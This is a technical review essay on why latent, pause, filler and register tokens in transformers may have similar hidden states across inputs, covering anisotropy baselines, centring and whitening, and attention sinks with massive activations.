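There seems to be no published figure for the cosine similarity between the states of a pause, filler or register token on different inputs, but other kinds of evidence exist.

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) reports that the nearest neighbours of a learned pause embedding in the vocabulary are common tokens such as the comma, the full stop and "the", with cosines between 0.25 and 0.46. These figures compare the pause token's fixed embedding with those of other tokens, so they don't measure how similar its hidden states are across different inputs.

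Filler tokens are ordinary tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots between a question and the place for the answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks studied them in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). Unlike the pause tokens of Goyal and colleagues, these fillers needed no special training. DeepSeek V3 solved 61.0% of small systems of equations with filler and 31.1% without it. Filler in front of the question gave no improvement, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the question.

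The researchers then tried to recover the intermediate values of each calculation from the hidden states at the filler positions. They multiplied the states by the output matrix to get token scores, subtracted the average scores across examples, and summed the results over the positions. The correct intermediate value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the model and task. The subtraction removes what the examples share, so what remains must differ between questions.

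A swap experiment supports the view that the hidden states at placeholder dots differ between inputs. For 500 pairs of addition problems, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at 100 dots in one problem with those from the other. The other problem's answer typically rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate tokens. The swap would have changed nothing if the dots had produced identical states on both problems.

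Different positions also held different information. When a problem required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the row of dots and the second later. The model used identical dots for different parts of the calculation. The states could still have a high cosine similarity.

The evidence on registers is similar but less direct. In image models without registers, a few patches have unusual hidden states that hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token's state. It was right 73.3% of the time with these outlier patches and 15.5% with normal ones. The outlier patches disappeared when the researchers added registers, and the researchers conclude that the registers had taken over this role. If so, a register's state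 can't be the same for every image.

Soft prompts at the start of a causal model's input have the same hidden states for every input by construction, so there is no need to measure their similarity. With gist tokens, a model learns to compress a prompt into the tokens so that it can discard the prompt, which works only if different prompts produce different hidden states.

The closest to a direct measurement comes from a paper on processing long contexts faster. *APE* (2025) compares tokens at the same position in different samples, using their key vectors instead of their hidden states. At the first position, the cosine similarity was about 1.0 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in every layer after the first. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Similarity was lower at later positions.

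The architecture doesn't force this result, because the paper describes the initial tokens as distinct. A key is a projection of the hidden state and may leave out some differences, so the hidden states could be less alike than the keys. Still, these similarities are as high as those of the latent tokens in the vision-language models, and they occur between different tokens that nobody trained to reason or serve as placeholders.

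## How alike would unrelated hidden states be anyway?

Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For 4,096 dimensions, *Centering before Pruning* (Wen, Lee and Choi, 2027) gives an angle of 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. But the hidden states of a trained transformer don't point in random directions. Two states that have only their layer in common often have a cosine far above zero, and in some models above 0.9. A cosine of 0.9 between the latent tokens of two questions would be extraordinary for random vectors, but whether it is unusual for hidden states depends on how alike the other states in the same model are.

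### How a shared vector raises every cosine

Write the hidden state for input i as hᵢ = m + dᵢ, where m is the average state over all inputs and dᵢ is the part specific to input i. The specific parts average to zero by definition. Let s² be their mean squared length. The dot product of two states is

hᵢ · hⱼ = |m|² + m · dᵢ + m · dⱼ + dᵢ · dⱼ

For two inputs chosen independently, the last three terms average to zero, which leaves |m|². The squared length of a state averages |m|² + s². If lengths don't vary much between inputs, the expected cosine is therefore

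E[cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²)

The earlier calculation for latent tokens gave the same formula, but it assumed that the specific parts had equal lengths and were at exact right angles. Here these conditions only have to hold on average. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives a more general version that covers averages of several tokens.

If m is three times as long as a typical specific part, the expected cosine is 9/10, or 0.90. If m is ten times as long, it is 100/101, or 0.99. The specific parts can be identical in the two cases, so the length of m alone can account for the difference. Centring subtracts m from every state, leaving only dᵢ and dⱼ, whose cosine averages about zero in both cases.

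The formula also implies that the length of the average state, divided by the average length of the states, should equal the square root of the expected cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both this ratio and the cosine at every layer of three code models. In StarEncoder the ratio ran from 0.97 to 0.99. Squaring these values gives 0.94 and 0.98, which match the lowest and highest measured cosines. In CodeLlama the lowest ratio was 0.85, which predicts a cosine of 0.72, and the lowest measured cosine was 0.74.

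*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a case very close to 3-to-1. Its 169 hidden states represent demographic groups, such as an age band combined with a political party. The ratio was 0.950, which predicts an average cosine of 0.90, and the median cosine between two groups at layer 17 was 0.90. This agreement doesn't show where m comes from, because the ratio almost determines the average cosine algebraically when the vectors have equal length.

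### One large coordinate

The shared vector can be spread over all coordinates or sit almost entirely in one. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model behind several latent-token systems, has hidden states with 3,584 coordinates. Suppose that 3,583 of them vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the part specific to each input has a length of about 60. If the last coordinate is 180 on every input, the shared part is three times as long as the specific part, and the cosine between two states is about 0.90. If it is 600, the cosine is about 0.99. Deleting that one coordinate brings the cosine back to about zero. Some tokens in real models do have values hundreds of times larger than typical ones, known as massive activations.

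Centring removes only the part of a large coordinate that is constant across inputs. Suppose the coordinate is 120 on half the inputs and 240 on the rest. After centring it is −60 or +60, and its square is half the squared length of a typical centred state. Two inputs with the same value then have a cosine of about 0.5, and two with different values have a cosine of about −0.5. The average cosine is close to zero, but each cosine depends mainly on this one coordinate.

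### From word vectors to transformers

Anisotropy is the tendency of states to point in similar directions. Researchers first described it in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that all word vectors shared a strong mean direction and a few top principal components, which encoded how frequent a word was rather than what it meant. They subtracted the mean and then removed the top components, which improved performance on downstream tasks. Removing the top components is the step that deals with a large coordinate that varies.

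Ethayarajh (2019), which also defined self-similarity, extended the analysis to the hidden states of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Later studies usually use its baseline, the average cosine between random pairs of states from the same layer. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the problem to a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate the cosine.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) illustrates how much correcting for anisotropy can change a conclusion. WEAT uses cosines to test for stereotypes in embeddings. The researchers ran ten versions of the test on seven models, before and after a correction called whitening. After whitening, a significant bias disappeared in 12 of the 70 combinations and a new one appeared in 10. Anisotropy can therefore hide differences as well as exaggerate similarities.

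Researchers agree less on the cause. One explanation is that training makes representations drift in a common direction. Godey and colleagues tested this in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) by examining character-level models, models for data other than text, and untrained layers. They found anisotropy in almost all of them, but not always alongside drift. They suspected self-attention, but acknowledged that untrained layers can't show what happens during training. Their follow-up, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), adds that queries and keys move along a shared direction as training proceeds, which lets attention concentrate on a few tokens. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the anisotropy to language. It argues that syntax favours a small number of directions, which training then amplifies, and that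 anisotropy may be a useful kind of compression rather than just a defect.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure isotropy. Strictly, isotropy means that variance is spread evenly over all dimensions, which mean cosine doesn't measure. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also uses IsoScore, which is computed from the variances along the principal directions and doesn't change when the mean shifts. A perfectly round cloud of states far enough from the origin would have a mean cosine of 0.99 and the best possible IsoScore. Mean cosine is still the right baseline for latent tokens because their similarity has been reported with that statistic.

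### How high the baseline is in practice

The baseline cosine similarity varies too much between models for any fixed value to count as high. It is lowest before the first layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives averages of 0.12 for the input embeddings of T5-large and 0.32 for those of RoBERTa-large. Wen and colleagues found 0.37 between the tokens of a single image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model.

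Deeper in the network, the figures are often much higher. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of 0.86 to 0.99 for random pairs across 21 models, at the layers it examines. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), values for twelve models range from 0.491 for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B. The training objective probably matters too. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports 0.93 to 0.97 on invoice text for DeBERTa, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, which was trained to compare sentences.

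Even within one model, the similarity of unrelated hidden states depends on which states are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme example from Mamba, a non-transformer model that carries a running state along the text. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for the averaged token outputs from the same model.

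Monet's cross-input similarity of 0.91 would thus be below the baseline in Gemma-3 1B and far above it in Mistral 7B. The relevant baseline is that of Monet's own final layer, and the best evidence on it is Li and colleagues' comparison, in which ordinary text and image tokens had low similarity across inputs. If that baseline is low, anisotropy of the whole layer can't be the main reason for the high similarity among latent tokens. Diera and colleagues report a much higher baseline for a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where random pairs had a cosine of at least 0.84 at every layer. But they first averaged the states over all the tokens of a program, which raises the cosine.

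### What averaging over tokens does

The average of n token states is m plus the average of n specific parts. If the specific parts are independent, they partly cancel, and the mean squared length of what remains falls from s² to s²/n. The shared vector stays as it was. For averages over p and q tokens, Mitra and Kumar derive

E[cos] ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/p)(1 + ρ/q)), where ρ = s²/|m|²

A simulation without a language model tested the formula on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and added the same vector of length 10 to all of them. By the formula, the expected cosine is 0.02 between two single vectors, 0.71 between two averages of 100 vectors each, and 0.79 between an average of 100 and an average of 333. The simulated cosines followed the formula.

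The effect of length is large in real data. Mitra and Kumar compared solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, using four code models. The ratio of token counts alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close the other languages seemed to Python. Their explanation is less well supported than the correlation. They found almost no length effect in averaged states from CLIP, a model of images and captions, and attributed this to a small ρ caused by low anisotropy. But by their definition, ρ is small when the shared vector is long, so low anisotropy would make ρ large. The tokens of a real text also share a topic, so their specific parts cancel less than independent ones would.

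It matters whether a study averaged latent tokens before comparing inputs, because averaging shrinks the parts that differ and so raises the similarity. Viveiros and colleagues instead joined each question's latent tokens end to end, so averaging did not inflate their similarities of 0.82 to 0.98.

### Which mean to subtract

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) sorted hidden states from the sixth layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Centring reduced the mean cosine similarity between the centres from 0.362 to 0.002. For the image model DINOv2, the mean fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Brzozowski and Chung compare the uncentred cluster centres to the stars of a distant galaxy, which lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

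The drop measures how much the shared vector contributed. The value near zero afterwards is much less informative than it looks, as a short proof in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) makes clear. If one subtracts the mean of K vectors from each of them, the results sum to zero, so the squared length of the sum is zero too:

0 = Σ |dᵢ|² + Σ dᵢ · dⱼ, with the second sum over all i ≠ j

The dot products between different vectors must therefore cancel the squared lengths. When the lengths are equal, the mean cosine is −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors contain. For 300 questions that is −0.003. Latent tokens that differed only by rounding errors would score the same as unrelated ones. For this reason, the group that proved this withdrew evidence from its own earlier report. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean of all activations, not of the cluster centres, so the identity is only approximate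 for their figures, but values near zero were still to be expected.

Subtracting the latent tokens' own mean therefore can't reveal whether they are unusually alike. It helps to split m in two. Let g be the part that all states in the layer share, l the part that only latent tokens share, and d the input-specific part. Suppose that these are at right angles, with lengths 3, 1 and 1. The expected cosine between latent tokens on different inputs is

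- 10/11, or 0.91, with nothing subtracted,
- 1/2 after subtracting g, and
- about 0 after subtracting both g and l, however small d is.

Only the middle figure distinguishes latent tokens from other states in the layer. Estimating g requires a reference set, such as ordinary tokens from the same layer. Image researchers often use a different mean. *Centering before Pruning* and *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) subtract the average of each image's own tokens. Subtracting the equivalent average for latent tokens would remove everything that the tokens of one question have in common, including any information about the question.

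A difference in means can also distort comparisons between two sets of vectors. Viveiros and colleagues found that latents predicted for one question were nearly always closer to latents predicted for an unrelated question than to their own oracle latents. Suppose the predictions reproduced the input-specific part of their targets perfectly, but the two sets had different shared vectors, at right angles to each other and three times as long as the specific part. Two unrelated predictions would have a cosine of 0.90, while a prediction and its own target would have a cosine of 0.10. A constant offset could produce this result on its own. It wouldn't explain why predictions in LVR are so much more alike than targets are, because that similarity is measured within each set.

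Centring loses information as well. Wen and colleagues used cosines to choose a varied subset of image tokens, so that a model could discard the rest. Centring spread the cosines out, and 32% of pairs fell below −0.5. But with 32 tokens kept per image, selecting by centred cosines did worse on most benchmarks than selecting by raw cosines. A centred cosine doesn't measure how far a token is from the mean, so a token with a tiny, random deviation can look as distinctive as one with a large deviation. Nearly collapsed latent tokens would have the same problem, so centred cosines should be reported with the lengths of the centred vectors.

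### Latent tokens after centring and whitening

After centring, whitening rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It multiplies each centred state by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. The centred vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

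Whitening removes the influence of large coordinates even when they vary, but it also magnifies weak directions, which may contain only noise. In one experiment in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), the variances ran from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards, so the weakest direction grew by a factor of about 50 relative to the strongest. No version of the cosine is the true one because, as the same paper points out, one can change the coordinates of a hidden layer and adjust the next layer to match. This changes the cosines but leaves the function the network computes exactly the same.

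In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues applied both corrections to LVR in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*. On 697 questions from BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, they compared each token with the next one in the same sequence. Their references were dummy tokens placed after the same input and the ordinary tokens the model would continue with.

| Mean cosine between neighbouring tokens | LVR latent tokens | Dummy tokens | Ordinary tokens |
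|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.482 |
| Centred | 0.817 | 0.998 | 0.521 |
| Whitened | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.095 |

Centring reduces the gap between latent and ordinary tokens from 0.41 to 0.30, so anisotropy seems to account for about a quarter of the excess similarity. This share depends on the correction, since whitening widens the gap to 0.51. In all three rows, neighbouring dummy tokens are more alike than neighbouring latent tokens after the same question, although the difference almost disappears with whitening.

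Xiao and colleagues don't specify which mean they subtracted, but it probably either included other states or was computed separately at each position. Subtracting one fixed vector leaves the difference between two neighbours unchanged. If that vector is the mean of the tokens' own states, those states also get shorter on average, and the same difference between shorter vectors should give a lower cosine. In the table, the cosine rose for dummy and ordinary tokens. The researchers also don't specify which states they used for whitening, and with 3,584 dimensions that choice could change the result considerably.

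All nine figures compare tokens within one sequence, so they can't show whether latent tokens are unusually alike across inputs. Two other results from the same study are more relevant because they compare different questions. The average cosine for LVR was 0.9960 between questions of the same task and 0.9907 between questions of different tasks. Judging by the labels, the researchers seem to have averaged each question's latent tokens first. The cosines are most likely raw. They can't have been centred on the questions' own mean, because the average over all pairs would then be about zero.

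These figures are hard to compare with those of Viveiros and colleagues because they come from averages over the 16 latent tokens for each question. If the tokens' specific parts were independent and the shared vector were the same at every step, a cosine of 0.9907 between averages would correspond to about 0.87 between single tokens. Because neighbouring latent tokens are so alike, averaging probably removed less of the specific parts than this assumes, and the value for single tokens would be higher. Measured as one minus the cosine, questions from different tasks are more than twice as far apart as questions from the same task, so at least part of the input-specific component varies with the task.

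A direct test would subtract the mean of a reference set from the same layer, then compare latent tokens at the same step on different inputs. It would do the same for dummy tokens after the same questions. The test would have to report the whole distribution of cosines, because the average might mislead. On BLINK, four principal directions contain 90% of the variance of LVR's latent tokens, compared with 428 for the image embeddings. When variance lies in so few directions, many pairs can have centred cosines near +1 or −1 that cancel in the average.

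## Are the tokens alike because they serve as attention sinks?

The few relevant measurements count against the idea that latent tokens are alike because they serve as attention sinks, although the most direct measurements seem not to have been published. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Li and colleagues found latent tokens far more alike across inputs than ordinary tokens in the same layer. Anisotropy affects every state in a layer, so the cause may be something that applies to only a few tokens, such as being a sink. The best-known sink is the first token of a text, and in some models its state is nearly the same on every input even when the architecture doesn't force this.

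### What a sink does

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. A head may respond only to a particular pattern, such as an earlier mention of the same name, and most of the time no token fits. But softmax weights always sum to 1, so the head distributes its full weight even when no token is relevant. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) calls this "attention underload".

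Suppose a head attends to 99 ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0. Every token gets a weight of 1/99, and the head adds the average of 99 irrelevant value vectors to the current state. Now add a first token with a score of 9. Its weight is e⁹/(e⁹ + 99), or about 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for the other 99. If its value vector is also short, the head adds almost nothing. When one of the ordinary tokens is relevant and scores 12, it gets 95% of the weight, and the head mostly adds that token's value vector. The sink's score acts as a threshold that other tokens' scores have to exceed.

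A sink therefore has a small value vector and a key that matches nearly all queries. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds that a sink must carry little information as well as receive high attention. Its examples include BERT's classification and separator tokens, the first token and strong delimiters in language models, and plain background patches in image models.

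### How to measure it

The most common metric comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For one head and a text of T tokens, let A(i, k) be the weight that token i gives to token k. The average attention that token k receives, from itself and all the tokens after it, is

αₖ = 1/(T − k + 1) · Σ A(i, k), summed over i = k, …, T

The sink metric for token k is the share of heads, across all layers, in which αₖ exceeds a threshold ε. Gu and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 and fixed T at 64, since the metric falls as texts get longer. If every token spread its attention evenly, α₁ would be about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that.

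Other definitions are much stricter. In one that Su and colleagues describe, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average over tokens by some factor, for example 1,000. Every token gives out a total weight of 1, so the average received is also 1, and a token can receive more than 1,000 times that only in a text of more than 1,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues measured the first token on ordinary text, on random tokens and on a single token repeated 64 times.

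| Share of heads in which the first token is a sink | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks still appear when the input is random tokens, so they don't depend on the text making sense. The zeros in the last column arise because Mistral and LLaMA encode position only through the distance between two tokens when they compute attention scores. When the input is one token repeated, attention averages identical values, so every copy provably ends up with the same hidden state. All the copies have the first token's massive activations, so they share the attention that one sink would otherwise receive. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, which keeps the copies distinct.

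### How the first token becomes a sink

In LLaMA3-8B, massive activations in a few dimensions make the first token's hidden state far longer than those of other tokens from about the second layer on. Its key and value vectors, however, are shorter than average. Gu and colleagues explain the first token's high attention scores by splitting the dot product of a query q and the first key k₁ into |q| · |k₁| · cos(q, k₁). The lengths contribute little, and the score is high because the cosine is much larger than for other keys.

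The normalisation step before attention helps explain how a very long state yields such an unusual key. It divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1, the root mean square is about 16. Dividing by it reduces the large coordinate to about 64 and the others to about 0.06, so almost nothing remains of what the small coordinates held about the word. The key then depends mainly on the large coordinate, and is nearly the same on every input if that coordinate is always large. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token works like a bias, a constant that absorbs attention without contributing to the output.

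*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the whole circuit that produces the sink. GPT-2 adds a learned bias b to every query, so each attention score includes the product of b and the key of the token receiving attention. This term is the same whichever token is attending. It is much larger for the first position than for any other, because the first feedforward block turns the first position vector into a few massive coordinates, and the bias responds most strongly to these coordinates.

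The researchers confirmed this by changing the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, averaged over heads and most layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
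| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove three massive coordinates from the keys | 0.367 |
| Remove three random coordinates from the keys | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, position determines which token becomes the sink, and it hardly matters what the first word is. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of GPT-2's circuit is missing from some architecture that still has sinks, so other models need a different circuit.

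### A first token that becomes the same on every input

A start token has a constant state because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so its first token varies with the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's first token still has nearly the same state across inputs after layer 7.

Before layer 7, the first token's state is about as long as the others. Within that layer, the change happens in three steps.

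1. The normalisation before the feedforward block multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The first token's state is concentrated on coordinates with large factors, so its normalised state is much longer than those of other tokens.
2. The feedforward block amplifies these coordinates further, until the state is hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the rest.
3. The residual connection carries the enlarged state into later layers, which add comparatively little and so barely change its direction.

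When the researchers removed the feedforward block, large values still appeared but faded in deeper layers. When they removed the normalisation, the large values persisted but were smaller. The feedforward block is therefore the main cause of the large values, and the normalisation affects their size.

Shi and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the first-token states of prompts from several tasks. They show the result as a heat map and give no average. They also varied prompt length from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, and the enlargement always occurred at layer 7.

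Varying the prompts' length and task is a weaker test than it seems, because the causal mask makes the first token's state independent of everything after it. Comparing prompts that start with different words is more informative, but Shi and colleagues don't specify how theirs started. If they used Qwen's chat format, which puts the same marker at the front of every prompt, the states had to be identical, as with a start token. But they describe the state as becoming consistent at layer 7, which suggests that the first tokens differed. *APE* also supports the result, since it found nearly identical first-position keys in two Llama models.

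If the first words did differ, a transformer can turn different inputs into nearly the same state without being trained to, which makes sinks a plausible model for latent tokens. The same study found an enlarging layer in ten models from five families, including layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B. LVR and Monet were built on the vision-language version of that model, so their attention heads probably already have a sink at the first position.

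### Why a constant state suits a sink

In the example above, the sink scored 9 on every input. Suppose its key varied between inputs, so that the score ranged from 7 to 11. At 7, the irrelevant tokens would get 8% of the weight instead of 1%. At 11, a relevant token with a score of 12 would get 73% instead of 95%. A constant key keeps the threshold the same, so training can adjust the other scores to it. Shi and colleagues similarly describe the first token's key as a fixed reference point.

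A constant value vector also helps. The head adds the sink's value with a weight close to 1, so a value that varied between inputs would add irrelevant variation to the state of every attending token. Later layers can compensate for a constant value. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has learned constants in the denominator of the softmax. Fu and colleagues describe these as virtual sink tokens, since they serve as sinks without having a hidden state.

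This reasoning fits the experiment in which Zhu and colleagues let the start token attend to the prompt. Later tokens then attended less to the start token and more to the prompt. However, the later layers were never trained on such a state, so any unfamiliar vector might have weakened the sink in the same way. A model also doesn't seem to need a strictly constant sink. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote out its reasoning, it averaged 74.3% on four image benchmarks with the altered token and 72.6% without it.

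Shi and colleagues consider the constancy a limitation because it makes attention less responsive to the input. They set some of the coordinates with the largest normalisation factors to zero in the first token's state, which raised the average over five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4% to at most 64.9%. But a model can depend heavily on this token even though its state carries almost no information about the input. Setting all the coordinates to zero lowered the average to 37.9%, and removing random coordinates reduced accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 80.3% to 56.0%.

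### Softmax or hidden states?

Researchers disagree about whether sinks come from softmax or from these unusual states.

The case for softmax rests on models trained without its constraint. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that computes each weight separately, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1. No sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues kept softmax but added a filter. For a token that can attend to i tokens, a weight a becomes

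max(0, a + τ/i)

where τ is a learned number that starts at −1. If attention is spread evenly, every a is 1/i and the result is exactly zero, so the head can switch itself off. They report that sinks weakened in the models they trained this way.

Shi and colleagues argue instead that sinks result from the first token's collapsed representation rather than from softmax. In Qwen3-4B, strong sinks appear at layer 8, directly after the layer that enlarges the token's state, and making the state less rigid weakens them. They also report a sink at layer 7, where attention runs before the feedforward block that enlarges the state, so the enlargement can't cause every sink. They attribute this earlier sink to a direction that the state already had.

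The two sides mostly explain different things. The sum-to-one constraint encourages sinks to form during training, and the trained network uses the unusual state to mark a token as a sink. Editing that state in a trained model shows that the sink depends on it, but not why training produced it. The sigmoid experiment is better evidence on that question, although it covers only fairly small models. Softmax alone isn't enough to produce sinks. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, softmax was present from the start, but sinks emerged only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Their frequency also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The first token was a sink in 15% of heads without weight decay and in 41% with a decay of 0.5.

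The dispute affects whether we should expect latent tokens to become sinks. If sinks arise because heads need one, a model with a working sink at the first position probably won't form more. If an unusual hidden state is enough, any token, including a latent one, could become a sink by acquiring large values in the right coordinates.

### Can a sink carry information about the input?

Zhu and colleagues cite a recent suggestion that sinks can carry global information and influence what the model writes. The suggestion comes from OutRo, a method for models that process video and sound. The causal mask normally prevents the first token from holding information about the rest of the prompt. OutRo lifts the mask at sink positions, but Zhu and colleagues note that its developers saw only marginal gains from that step alone.

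Sinks later in the sequence can attend to the tokens before them, so their states can vary with the input. In image models without a causal mask, any patch can attend to the whole image. The outlier patches that Darcet and colleagues studied in such models show plain background, but their hidden states have unusually large norms and hold information about the whole image. Such a token can attract attention and still differ from one image to the next.

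Being a sink therefore doesn't guarantee a constant state. The first token of a causal model is a special case because it can't attend to any other token. A latent token can attend to the image and the question, so even proof that it was a sink would only partly explain its similarity across inputs.

### Do answers attend to latent tokens?

If latent tokens were sinks of the same kind as the first token, they would

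- receive much more attention than their share,
- have very long hidden states in the middle layers,
- have a few coordinates that dominate those states, and
- have small value vectors.

The best available evidence comes from measurements of attention, and it goes against the sink account. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao et al.) averaged LVR's attention over all layers and heads on 200 questions about high-resolution photographs, with eight latent tokens per question. The answer tokens attended only weakly to the latent tokens, whereas a strong sink would appear as a bright column in the attention map.

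The map can't rule out sinks entirely. Averaging over all heads can hide a few in which the latent tokens dominate, whereas the metric of Gu and colleagues would count those heads. The map also groups the image and question tokens into bins, so it doesn't compare the latent tokens with the first token directly. And if eight nearly identical tokens shared the role of one sink, as the repeated tokens did in LLaMA, each would look weak individually, so their combined weight is the fairer measure. Xiao and colleagues don't report this total, only that it was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, by 0.0099 on the benchmark MMVP and by 0.0029 on BLINK. These differences are too small to be much evidence for or against either account.

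The evidence for text-only models is similar. *MUX* (2026) introduces a rival to CODI and compares the attention that the two methods' latent tokens receive from the words introducing the answer. Its measure divides the total weight on the latent tokens by their share of the sequence:

lift = α_lat / (K / N)

Here α_lat is the attention to all K latent tokens, and N is the number of preceding tokens. If six latent tokens make up a tenth of the sequence and receive 30% of the attention, the lift is 3. A sink would have a lift well above 1. According to *MUX*, CODI's attention is diffuse and largely bypasses the latent tokens.

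This comparison uses only the last layer, which isn't the best place to look for sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues left GPT-2's last layer out of their averages because sinks are known to be weaker there. *MUX* treats the higher attention to its own latent tokens, found on 85.1% of problems, as a sign that its model makes better use of them. Higher attention alone can't establish that, because a sink with no useful content would also receive it.

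The position of latent tokens is another reason to doubt that they are sinks. Fu and colleagues trained models with the same fixed token inserted at a chosen position in every text. At the second position, it drew attention away from the first token, but from about the sixteenth position on, the first token remained the sink. A fixed token can therefore become a sink, but apparently only near the beginning of the text, and latent tokens come after the question and often after hundreds of image tokens. These models also had the fixed token throughout pre-training, while latent tokens are added afterward, when the model already has a sink.

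In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, the circuit also suggests that latent tokens are not sinks. The keys that GPT-2 derives from later position vectors point away from the query bias, so this part of the score lowers attention to them. A latent token could still become a sink if the vector fed back to it contained the same massive coordinates as the first token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed position signals of the first two tokens, attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.035. The sink therefore depends on that signal, and the circuit would in principle work wherever the signal occurs. It is unknown whether latent training ever produces it.

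### Lengths, coordinates and values

No one seems to have published measurements of the length of latent tokens' hidden states in the middle layers, or of their largest coordinates. For LVR's final-layer states, the distance to the training targets gives a rough upper limit on length. On BLINK, Xiao and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.42 and a cosine of 0.21 between free-running latent tokens and their targets. Over 3,584 coordinates, that error corresponds to a distance of about 71. With a cosine of 0.21, a latent token can then be no longer than about 73, assuming the averages are representative of single tokens.

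This rules out coordinates in the hundreds or thousands in the vector that LVR feeds back, but not a dominant coordinate, since a single value of 60 would fit within the limit and still account for most of the squared length. Measurements at the final layer also can't settle whether latent tokens have massive activations. Shi and colleagues found that the last layers of Qwen3-4B behave differently from the middle ones, and Coconut normalises its final state before feeding it back, which would shrink any extreme length. A latent token could have massive activations in the middle layers, where they would affect attention, even if the published figures don't show them.

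The small number of directions along which latent tokens vary isn't evidence of massive activations either. Besides the four directions for BLINK, Xiao and colleagues report that 51 directions cover 90% of the variance of LVR's latent tokens on VisCoT, compared with 404 for image embeddings. But a direction can mix all 3,584 coordinates, so variation along a few directions need not be confined to a few coordinates. Variance also measures deviation from the mean, so a massive coordinate with the same value on every input would add nothing to it.

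No one has measured the tokens' value vectors either. Li and colleagues found that changing the latent tokens had little effect on answers, but this doesn't establish that their values are small. A token contributes its attention weight times its value, so a small weight could also explain the result. An attention sink would have a large weight and a small value. For LVR and CODI, the attention measurements instead favour a small weight, in which case the values could be any size.

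### Pause, filler and register tokens

For placeholder tokens, the answer depends on the type.

The attention-sink explanation doesn't fit the filler dots in the two large models that Brauer and colleagues studied. Their swap experiment showed that later tokens used information from the dots, whereas a sink, as Su and colleagues use the term, supplies almost none.

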